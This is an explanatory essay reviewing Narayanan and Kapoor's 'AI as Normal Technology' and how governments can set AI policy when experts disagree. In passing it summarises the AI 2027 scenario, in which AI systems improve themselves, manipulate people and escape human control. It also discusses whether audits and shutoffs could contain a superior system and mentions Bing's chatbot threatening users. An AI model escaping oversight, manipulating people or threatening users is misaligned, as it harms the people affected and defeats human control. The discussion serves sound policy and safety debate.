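# Narayanan and Kapoor on making AI policy without betting on one forecast

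## Two views of AI's future and the choice they pose for policy

Experts disagree about how far and how fast artificial intelligence will develop, and governments have to act before anyone can settle the question. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that governments should therefore prefer robust policies, which help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They want governments to gather evidence about AI, require more openness from the companies that build it, and strengthen society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it.

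The argument comes from "AI as Normal Technology", an essay of about 15,000 words that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. Narayanan is a professor of computer science, and Kapoor was then a doctoral candidate. They had published *AI Snake Oil*, a book on what AI can and cannot do, in 2024. The essay spread much further than they expected, and by September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) were calling it the most influential thing either of them had done, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They renamed their newsletter after the essay and began turning it into a book.

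Narayanan and Kapoor mean the statement "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe today's AI as a tool rather than a humanlike intelligence, and predict that its large economic and social effects will take decades to arrive. They also argue that people should stay in control of AI, which they think is possible without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. A reader can accept some of these claims without the others. For example, many people who agree that current AI is a tool doubt that it will stay one.

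### The normal-technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. A normal technology can also have unpredictable effects. The guide gives the example of AI companions and "AI psychosis", a label for mental-health crises linked to chatbots that flatter their users, both of which surprised most observers. Such effects make governments' job harder because officials must respond to problems that nobody listed in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world, but that it would not have signaled their disagreement with people who treat AI as an exception to history.

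The label rests on a claim that a long causal chain runs from what AI systems can do to what happens in society. Narayanan and Kapoor, adapting the standard theory of how innovations spread, divide this chain into four stages. Researchers develop methods, companies build applications on them, people adopt the applications and learn how to use them, and then organizations, laws and working habits adapt, which often takes collective action. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with software: large language models are the method, an AI code editor is the application, individuals making simple apps for themselves are the early adopters, and extreme personalization of software is the eventual adaptation.

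Each stage has its own speed limit, and the essay offers a case for most of them:

- Between methods and applications, the obstacle is often the cost of mistakes. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but the loop took more than two decades because safety limited how far engineers could scale up each round.
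- In adoption, access runs ahead of use. A survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI in August 2024, yet that use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.
- Adaptation is slower still. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, electrification hardly showed up in productivity statistics. The gains came once factory owners redesigned whole buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organized workers.

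Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on the electricity case, and they openly assume that AI is like it. They expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies unless specific evidence points the other way. The survey figures are from 2024 and measure use at one moment, so they are consistent with slow diffusion but don't establish that it will last.

If the chain is right, the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it. In one example from the essay, the company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the model used information that came after the diagnosis it was supposed to make. The harm depended on how hospitals used the tool, so hospitals, regulators and insurers all had a chance to prevent it. Narayanan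 and Kapoor conclude from cases like this that many people between the laboratory and the public can shape what AI does, and that the speed of laboratory progress therefore matters less than it seems to.

The thesis predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing quickly, so neither a weak product nor a breakthrough should do much to change anyone's opinion of it. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, interest in the essay surged, and the guide said that these new sympathizers had probably misunderstood it. The reasoning is consistent, but it leaves less evidence that could count against the thesis, mostly evidence about how quickly workplaces and institutions change.

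### The superintelligence view

On the superintelligence view, AI may soon far exceed human abilities and escape human control. The usual example is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published two weeks before the essay. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) traces the central idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned that a machine better than people at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion".

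In Farrell's summary of the scenario, AI companies use AI to speed up their own research. Each generation of systems helps build a stronger one (recursive self-improvement), and within a few years the systems surpass human intelligence. They become very good at predicting and manipulating people, and they begin to escape human control, perhaps by exploiting the rivalry between the United States and China. In the better outcome, people barely manage to keep the AI half-constrained. In the worse one, by 2035 machines have displaced humanity and are spreading through the solar system. Kokotajlo still gave early dates in a debate that Patel (2026) summarized in November 2026 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He expected superintelligence in 2027 and put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%. The other debater, Ege Erdil, put that chance at around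 20%.

Both camps expect AI capabilities to keep growing but disagree about what happens next. Narayanan and Kapoor break the feared catastrophe into two steps, in which more capable systems first gain more power over the world and systems with enough power then escape human control. Existential-risk writers, who think advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanent loss of control, are pessimistic about blocking the first step, so they look to alignment, meaning techniques that keep even a very powerful system from acting against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that alignment can be the main defense. They think people can deny AI systems dangerous power by fairly ordinary means: giving a system access only to what its task requires, auditing it, installing automatic shutoffs, and withholding important decisions until it has proved reliable on smaller ones.

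The deepest disagreement between the camps is probably over whether those limits would hold against a system much better than its overseers at finding ways around them. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise that AI could outmatch its overseers in this way, since they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with the help of AI. Audits and shutoffs will do little to reassure anyone who finds that premise plausible.

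The two sides disagree about recursive self-improvement in the same way. Alexander, replying to the essay, treated it as a crux and was surprised to find so little about it. The guide answers that a system cannot remove bottlenecks in the outside world by improving its own design, although a footnote concedes that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. Narayanan (2026) has since made a similar concession in the main text of *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference. He called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones. This seems a narrower claim than the guide's, which extended the framework to self-improving AI. Narayanan still holds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

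### Why the authors expect no consensus

Narayanan and Kapoor call each of these positions a worldview, meaning a set of assumptions, vocabulary, ways of reading evidence, methods, predictions and possibly values that support one another. Someone who assumes that AI resembles electricity will read the adoption figures as slow and take that as confirmation, while someone who expects a sharp break will see hundreds of millions of users within a few years and conclude the opposite. The guide reports that each side grows more certain of its own reading as more adoption data comes in.

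The two sides also have trouble debating each other, for related reasons. The *AI 2027* authors ask what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045 and consider the lack of an answer a defect. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such detailed scenarios only make sense to people who already share the *AI 2027* view. They also declined to answer Alexander point by point, because they think the two sides do not agree on what they disagree about.

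The disagreement is also political. According to the essay, the AI safety camp was already well established when its opponents came together in 2024, especially during the fight over a California AI safety bill. Narayanan and Kapoor support efforts to make the debate less hostile, but they expect the differences in worldview to persist even if it becomes more civil, and probably even with better data, so a government that waits for experts to agree will wait a long time.

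Many readers have looked for a position in between. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this is harder than it looks, because the two worldviews rest on different accounts of how technology affects society, and a mixture can easily contradict itself. They think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. They also suggest that their view may be the moderate one, since they expect AI to change work about as much as the bolder labor economists predict.

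The same guide weakens this warning. It separates the case for slow economic effects from the case that AI is controllable, and allows that a person can coherently accept one and doubt the other. Someone who expects offices and hospitals to change slowly, but worries that a few very capable systems will escape control in the meantime, holds a middle position. Other writers reject the line between the two poles. Farrell prefers to compare AI with markets and bureaucracies, large impersonal systems that process information and rearrange relations among people. Narayanan and Kapoor now use two dimensions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a nonprofit research lab, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) ask separately whether a person takes AI's transformative potential seriously and whether that person takes the bottlenecks seriously. They answer yes to both, and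 complain that many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics ignore the bottlenecks.

### The policy dilemma

Policies that protect against one future can increase the danger in the other. If AI may become an uncontrollable superintelligence, it makes sense to keep powerful systems in few hands, where the state can watch them. Narayanan and Kapoor call such policies nonproliferation. Examples are export controls on chips, licenses for building powerful models, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall these models after release.

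If AI is normal technology, the main dangers come from people who use it for their own ends: terrorists, hostile states, would-be autocrats and, most commonly, companies that profit at others' expense. Restricting AI to a handful of firms gives those firms more market power and leaves fewer checks on them. It also means a flaw in one model can spread to every product built on it. The remedy on this view is to spread AI widely, partly through open models, so that competitors and defenders have it too. But if the superintelligence view is right, that openness may release something no one can contain.

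Legislators faced with two camps usually compromise, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this is unlikely to work. They don't argue the point at length, but a hypothetical case illustrates it. Suppose a government licensed only the dozen largest developers. The license would still shield them from competition, the harm that worries one camp, while a dozen separate projects could be far too many for the camp that fears a single escape. Each camp would accept the policy's drawbacks without getting the protection it wanted. The argument is strongest where a policy must cross some threshold to do any good, and weaker where protection comes in degrees. Narayanan and Kapoor make one such exception for research funding, where they call compromise healthy because money can go to both camps' questions. They also reject the other common approach, weighing each future by its probability, because they think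 nobody has sound grounds for estimating those probabilities.

What remains is a set of measures on which the camps need not compromise, since the measures help in either future. Narayanan and Kapoor's term for them is "no regret" policies. They include:

- transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI
- duties to report serious incidents
- protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers
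- early warning systems
- more technical expertise inside government.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals for resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and adapt, into four groups, three of which consist of such measures. The policies still have ordinary drawbacks, and governments will have to balance the interests of industry against everyone else's, but that has little to do with whose forecast is right. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor prioritize common ground on policy over agreement in belief, and warn that even the easy measures will be a huge challenge in practice.

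The proposal runs into difficulty with the remaining group of policies, which contains promoting competition, including through open model releases, and dividing oversight among many regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor say that these steps help if AI is normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend that governments pursue them cautiously, stay ready to change course, and reject nonproliferation. They tell policymakers not to stake everything on one worldview, yet part of their advice depends on the worldview they argue for being right. A government persuaded only that experts will go on disagreeing has good reason to adopt the no-regret measures, but it would need a further argument to choose openness over restriction.

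## The case against basing policy on one forecast

Many existential-risk writers would choose between openness and restriction by estimating how likely a catastrophe is, multiplying that by how bad it would be, and comparing the result with the cost of prevention. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not make AI policy this way. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nobody has sound grounds for the probabilities.
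2. Nobody knows the costs and benefits of each policy either, sometimes to the point of not knowing whether it would help or hurt.
3. A liberal state should not restrict freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
4. Governments should therefore be pluralist, preferring policies that people with very different values can accept, and those policies should also be robust.

Even critics of the essay like much of the conclusion, so most of the dispute is about the steps that lead to it.

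### Probabilities without a basis

Narayanan and Kapoor gave the fullest version of the first step of the argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They see only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic.

The usual way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events. A car insurer, for example, looks at accidents among comparable drivers. Choosing a different comparison group, or reference class, might change the insurer's estimate by 20%, which it can tolerate. For human extinction caused by AI, the reference classes forecasters have tried include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is evidence about whether someone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

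A forecaster can also reason from a model. No asteroid has ended civilization, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. AI forecasters have no comparable model. Some estimate the computing power that a humanlike AI would need by assuming that it must match the brain. That assumption is much shakier than anything in the asteroid model, and the estimate leaves out loss of control.

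That leaves personal judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among the forecasting specialists, the median was 0.38% and the upper quartile was 1%.

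Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that track records can show whom to trust. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the second is worse under one standard scoring rule, and around a trillion under another. But if they answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand would be enough under either rule. No tournament comes near even that number, so a person can exaggerate rare risks for a whole career without it showing in their scores.

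Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters' estimates of AI risk tend to be too high. People who fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting, and one common scoring rule sets no limit on the penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why forecasters might guess too low, because the high estimates, which advocates of restriction cite, are the ones that need defending. This argument concerns the burden of proof and does not make low estimates more likely to be right.

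Existential-risk writers can reply that policy does not need a precise number. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) note that many experts put the chance of extinction around 10%. They call that unacceptable and want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI training. They add that the nuclear industry and many others take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. By that standard, even the specialists' 0.38% looks high. But this reply depends on the true figure not being far below all of these estimates, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody knows whether that is so.

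### Speculative risks

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay adds a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Barring human intervention, the true chance was either 0% or 100%, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. An analyst who puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10% is mostly uncertain about events that have not happened yet, and more observation would do little to reduce that uncertainty.

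Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true probability may be zero and research could settle whether it is. By this definition, an impact by the asteroid 2024 YR4 was a speculative risk, and nuclear war is not. They consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against the intent of its developer or user, by far the most speculative risk they discuss. This risk depends on assumptions about how people build and deploy AI, and they think research can check those assumptions.

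Scott Alexander called the line between speculative and other risks incoherent in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. He argues that forecasts of nuclear war vary widely too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the lower quartile for a nuclear war before 2050 was 16% and the upper quartile 40%, and two skilled groups once gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed by a factor of ten. Someone with perfect foresight would put both nuclear war and an AI catastrophe at either 0% or 100%. In both cases, a fact that nobody yet knows could be decisive, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon. Alexander grants that AI is the harder case but sees only a difference of degree.

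Disagreement among forecasts of nuclear war doesn't affect the definition, which depends only on whether the risk could be zero. It does weaken the complaint about probabilities, because governments prepare for nuclear war without agreeing on how likely it is. The point about foresight is stronger. Whether future systems will pursue hidden goals depends partly on how training works, which researchers can study now, and partly on what companies later decide to build, which they can't. Misalignment seems to involve both kinds of uncertainty, but the asteroid comparison fits only the kind that researchers can study now.

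Alexander also thinks the category encourages people to ignore whatever falls into it, and he compares this with early 2020. On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. One group extrapolated from its rapid spread in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. The other argued that very bad outcomes are rare and that this one depended on unproven assumptions, such as the virus spreading equally well in other countries. Alexander complains that people who were deeply uncertain acted as if they were certain they were safe.

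The analogy is imperfect. Earlier pandemics supplied a reference class and the growth curve supplied a simple model, and AI forecasts lack both. Alexander anticipates this objection and says that people at the time did not treat the evidence that way. He is right that a lack of proof is not evidence of safety. However, Narayanan and Kapoor want speculative risks to be researched, not ignored, and astronomers did not ignore YR4. The two sides disagree about what governments should do if the danger might arrive before the research is finished, and the essay gives no clear rule for that case.

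### Costs and benefits of unknown sign

The standard method of cost-benefit analysis is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each policy and pick the policy with the highest total. Even if the probabilities were sound, Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust the values. Some people regard extinction as almost infinitely bad because it would also prevent all future lives. On that view, even a tiny probability of extinction outweighs everything else, much as in Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

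Narayanan and Kapoor also think nobody can reliably predict what the policies would do. A ban on open-weight models might prevent a disaster, or it might leave defenders without the tools they need. Nobody can measure the benefits people would forgo, either.

This step also undermines Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice. If nobody knows whether a policy helps or hurts, nobody knows that restriction hurts. Yet in 2024 they said restrictions on AI development were likely to increase existential risk, and in 2025 they told governments to reject nonproliferation. Both are confident claims that restriction hurts. They may be correct, but they rest on arguments about how restrictions work in practice, so a reader who accepts them is no longer relying on uncertainty.

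### What a liberal state may do

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that officials who limit people's freedom owe them reasons they could accept. A developer who must withdraw an open model because of a speculative future risk can fairly ask what supports the risk estimate, and a forecaster's good record on elections does little to support it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore treat requiring a license to build AI differently from public spending on defenses. They also report that, in their experience, many of the scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill did so because the case for it depended on premises they did not share.

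Alexander objects that Narayanan and Kapoor's own list of social risks, which includes AI eroding social trust and entrenching discrimination, would fail these tests. No precise model gives the probability that AI will erode trust, and reasonable people disagree about how far the state should go to prevent discrimination.

He is mostly right about trust. The objection is weaker for harms that have already begun, such as the job losses among copywriters and translators that the essay mentions. The liberty principle applies only to restrictions, so a government can still worry about social trust and pay for journalism. But Narayanan and Kapoor also want some compulsion, including transparency requirements and taxes on AI companies. Their principle must therefore permit burdens that some reasonable people reject, at least when those burdens are light. The remaining question is how heavy a burden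 the evidence can justify.

Permitting something can also impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. If a company releases a model that turns out to be dangerous, the people it harms could reasonably have rejected the belief that it was safe. Liberals commonly put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict conduct that mainly affects the person who chooses it, but doing so is much more contested when the possible harm falls on everyone.

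Narayanan and Kapoor replied briefly to Alexander in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, saying that he mostly talks past them. That complaint was fair on one topic. Alexander had argued that evolution gives us no reason to think humans forecast as well as possible, but they had meant people equipped with data and tools, whose abilities improve as the tools do. They did not reply to his objections about nuclear forecasts, the pandemic or the social risks. Appealing to rival worldviews does not answer those objections, because they do not depend on believing in superintelligence. Someone who thinks AI is like electricity can still ask why the lack of a model should disqualify one risk and not another.

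### Choosing without probabilities

The fourth step depends on how a government tests whether a policy is robust. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor asked that a policy be helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible, which tests only the low end of the range of risk. The definition in their 2025 essay covers both ends, but it still seems to compare a policy with doing nothing. If so, a measure could pass the test by helping in every future, even if it did far too little in one of them.

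An example shows how much this leaves undecided. Suppose a government can restrict access to powerful AI, promote open access, or take only the measures that both camps support. The losses below are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Policy | Loss if AI is normal | Loss if superintelligence comes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Open access | 10 | 100 | 80 |
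| Shared measures only | 20 | 60 | 40 |

If *p* is the probability that superintelligence comes, the expected loss is 40 − 20*p* for restriction, 10 + 90*p* for open access and 20 + 40*p* for shared measures only. Open access has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below 1/5, shared measures when it is between 1/5 and 1/3, and restriction when it is above 1/3. Informed people's estimates of *p* fall in all three ranges, so this method can't identify the best policy without a value for *p* that, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, nobody has.

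Some decision rules need no probabilities. One is to minimize the largest regret, where regret is the extra loss from not having picked the best policy for the future that arrives. If AI is normal, open access is best with a loss of 10, so restriction has a regret of 30 and shared measures a regret of 10. If superintelligence comes, restriction is best with a loss of 20, so open access has a regret of 80 and shared measures 40. The last column gives the larger figure for each policy, and the rule picks restriction. (A "no regret" measure in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense can still have a large regret in this one.)

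If restriction works badly, perhaps because rival states evade it, its loss under superintelligence might be 70 instead of 20. Shared measures would then be the best choice in that future. Their largest regret would drop to 10, against 30 for restriction and 40 for open access, so they would be the choice under the rule. Restriction would be worse than shared measures in both futures, and therefore unjustified at any value of *p*. The choice under the rule switches to shared measures as soon as restriction's loss under superintelligence rises above 30.

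A government that refuses to guess *p* may therefore still end up restricting AI. Evidence that restriction fails would change its decision, and Narayanan and Kapoor's advice relies heavily on the claim that restriction does fail. With these numbers, the rule never selects open access, which they cautiously recommend.

### How both camps' forecasts have fared

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, an area where a forecaster can build up a record, and they credit Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* with a good record. In 2021 Kokotajlo described what AI would look like in 2026, and they found the technical predictions eerily accurate. The predictions about social effects were mostly wrong about the direction of change, as Kokotajlo conceded.

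Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three *AI 2027* authors, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk. They all expected the world of early 2029 to look basically like the present, with AI still unable to discover new science independently, though the *AI 2027* authors only barely agreed. Those three authors had recently moved their median dates for AI that matches top humans at virtually everything from 2028, 2031 and 2031 to 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively.

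The forecast about science failed within about a year. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal model found the core algorithm on October 16, 2026, with no human input. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula of a certain simple form. The algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. A defender of the forecast could say that mathematics is not science, and the statement did not define "science". In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor had warned about this kind of ambiguity in milestone forecasts. On an ordinary reading, though, both camps were wrong, and both had expected slower progress.

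The failed prediction supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distrust of forecasts and arguably extends it to near-term capabilities, which should be easier to forecast than extinction. People with opposed views had agreed on the prediction, and it failed more than two years early. But this is not a reason for governments to wait, because powerful AI could also arrive sooner than forecast.

The damage to the normal-technology view is smaller. In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that their view would have failed if AI as capable as top humans were in use within a decade, and one theorem falls far short of that. The view also predicts that discoveries will come before practical effects, and this case fits that prediction. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Szeider calculated that a parallel algorithm from an OpenAI model amounts to exhaustive search on any input that a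 computer could hold in memory.

The essay argued that AI would probably need slow experiments on people or organizations to advance scientific knowledge. But mathematics and algorithm design need no such experiments, and AI research consists partly of this kind of work. One of the essay's limits on the speed of AI progress now seems to apply less broadly, and the exceptions include part of AI research, the field that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

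The essay also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In text chats about British policy, AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, had prepared for hours and could win £1,000. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

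Neither task matches the prediction, because people lose nothing by changing their opinion about a policy and often give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had discounted both kinds of test in advance, including one in which participants gave up a £20 bonus. They had also allowed the humans to work in teams with simple tools. In the opinion experiments, the researchers prompted the AI to persuade by providing information, which is closer to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls rational persuasion than to manipulation. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), earlier studies also focused on public policy, so the prediction remains largely untested.

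The reason the AI succeeded is a bigger problem for the essay than the success itself. The AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that human slowness matters in few tasks outside games such as chess, and had said that in persuasion people already perform close to the limit. Slowness mattered a good deal in text conversation, which weakens the reasoning behind their prediction, though the prediction still stands.

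## Gathering evidence and requiring transparency

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments can reduce their uncertainty about AI, even if they can never remove it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they make reducing it a policy goal in its own right. They want officials to pursue this goal themselves instead of leaving it to experts, and they propose four ways to do so.

One proposal is to fund research on neglected questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI safety research concentrates on what harm models can do and pays too little attention to what people do with them. For example, researchers know very little about how criminals and hostile states actually use AI. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, takes its cases from news reports, so it contains only what journalists chose to cover. Narayanan and Kapoor would also fund reviews that pull scattered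 findings together, and joint studies by researchers with opposed worldviews.

Scott Alexander, in his reply for the AI Futures Project, calls the complaint false. He says that papers on topics such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences, though he cites no count. He also notes that Microsoft reported more than 400 people working on bias, privacy and fairness in 2024, while he estimates that all companies combined have about 125 researchers working on catastrophic misalignment. His estimate uses a projection that the number of such researchers worldwide would grow from an estimated 300 in late 2022 to 500 by 2025, and assumes that a quarter of them work at companies.

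The estimate is rough, but it would have to be too low by a factor of three to reverse the comparison. Still, it doesn't fully resolve the complaint, because research on bias in hiring software won't reveal how fraud gangs use chatbots. There can be hundreds of fairness researchers and still nobody studying the questions Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. The case for new funding is stronger for those gaps than for "normal technology" research in general.

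The second proposal, monitoring how people use AI and how it fails, may need regulation, because grants can't obtain facts that companies keep to themselves. Several of the no-regret measures, such as compulsory incident reports, would help with this monitoring. A case from May 2026 shows what outsiders miss when disclosure is voluntary. Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines by Google's own account. Google had not released the prompt, code or logs, so nobody outside the company could check whether the agents had copied one of the many student operating systems on the internet.

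Officials can also tell researchers what kind of evidence they would act on. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is marginal risk, the risk that a technology adds to what people could already do without it. Suppose 4 in 100 would-be attackers would succeed with a search engine and 5 in 100 with a chatbot. The chatbot's marginal risk is then 1 in 100, which is the figure to weigh against its benefits. For an open-weight model, the usual comparison is with closed models that anyone can pay to use. The result depends heavily on the baseline. If regulators compare each new model only with the one before it, each increase can look small while the total risk grows.

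Narayanan and Kapoor's last proposal is to count a policy's effect on evidence among its advantages and disadvantages. Their example shows that a policy can make one kind of evidence easier to gather and another harder. Open models help outside researchers study risks by letting them run and modify the models themselves, but closed models are easier to monitor because every request goes through the company's servers. A government therefore has a reason to favor open models if it wants to know how models work internally, and closed models if it wants to know what criminals do with them.

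### What an answer would be worth

The invented losses used earlier to compare three policies can also be used to calculate the value of evidence. A government that learned which future it faced before choosing a policy would pick open access if AI is normal, with a loss of 10, and restriction if superintelligence comes, with a loss of 20. If *p* is the probability of superintelligence, the government's expected loss would be 10(1 − *p*) + 20*p*, or 10 + 10*p*.

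For any *p* strictly between 0 and 1, every policy chosen without knowing the answer has a higher expected loss than the informed government's choice. At *p* = 0.3, the best uninformed choice is the shared measures, with an expected loss of 32, while the informed government expects to lose 13. The difference of 19 is the value of information, the largest added loss the government should accept to learn the answer before choosing. This value peaks at 20 when *p* = 1/3 and falls to 4 at *p* = 0.05 and 3 at *p* = 0.9. The calculation fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument because people who disagree about *p* can still agree that the answer is worth having, although anyone nearly certain of either future will place little value on it.

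The research is worth less if its answer comes late. Suppose the answer arrives halfway through the period, losses in the normal future build up evenly, and a superintelligence does all its damage before the answer arrives. A government that relies on the shared measures while it waits would lose 15 in the normal future and 60 in the superintelligence future. At *p* = 0.3, its expected loss is 28.5, so the research is worth only 3.5. A government that restricts access while it waits would lose 25 in the normal future and 20 in the superintelligence future, an expected loss of 23.5.

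The value of research is therefore not a reason to forgo precautions in the meantime. With these numbers, temporary restriction is better than the shared measures whenever *p* is above 1/5, provided that restriction works and the government later lifts it. Existential-risk writers can use this calculation to argue for a pause, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that restriction works.

Evidence is also less useful if the government can no longer act on it. Researchers may learn a lot from the release of an open-weight model, but the release cannot be undone.

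### Agreement between the camps

Both camps want more of this evidence. Their November 2025 joint statement in Asterisk grew out of a workshop that July at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days there looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini brought the two groups of authors together and wrote a first draft, which the others revised until they were satisfied that it represented their views. They agreed on several measures:

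- Developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures, and should publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe.
- Independent auditors should evaluate systems regularly during training and again at the end.
- Whistleblowers need stronger protection, and outside researchers need safe harbors, meaning protection from penalties for testing models in good faith.
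- Governments need technical staff who can follow the industry and, especially where national security is at stake, evaluate models.

They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion, or anything like one, would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such an explosion would happen, but they object to the secrecy because it would prevent oversight no matter how far the process went. All five want information about capabilities, control techniques and safety incidents to reach the public quickly.

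Alexander had already called Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents", since many of their policy recommendations match his own group's. The other 25% concerns what to do when goals conflict. Alexander thinks governments should then bear in mind that AI may be the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced, and he reads Narayanan and Kapoor as leaning the other way.

The joint statement's forecast that AI would not soon make scientific discoveries on its own proved wrong within about a year. This does little to weaken the case for the policies, since none of them depends on slow progress, and faster progress makes it more urgent to pass them.

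### Evidence as a reason for delay

Calls for more evidence can also be a way to avoid acting. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, place Narayanan and Kapoor in a loose coalition that wants strong evidence before governments commit to major AI rules. The coalition also includes Gavin Newsom, the governor who vetoed California's AI safety bill, and a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz who wants to know AI's marginal risk before any new regulation. Casper and colleagues stress that these people often disagree. They compare the coalition's language with earlier fights over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which industries kept calling for more research until long after regulation was needed.

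They also argue that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to reveal. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger*'s nine flights without disaster helped lead engineers to neglect warnings before the launch that destroyed it.

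Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. They conclude that it is not a legitimate reason to postpone process rules, because these rules produce the missing evidence and usually cost little. They list 15 goals for process regulation, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, records of computing power and documented shutdown procedures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully met nine and the United Kingdom only one, a government institute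 for AI risks.

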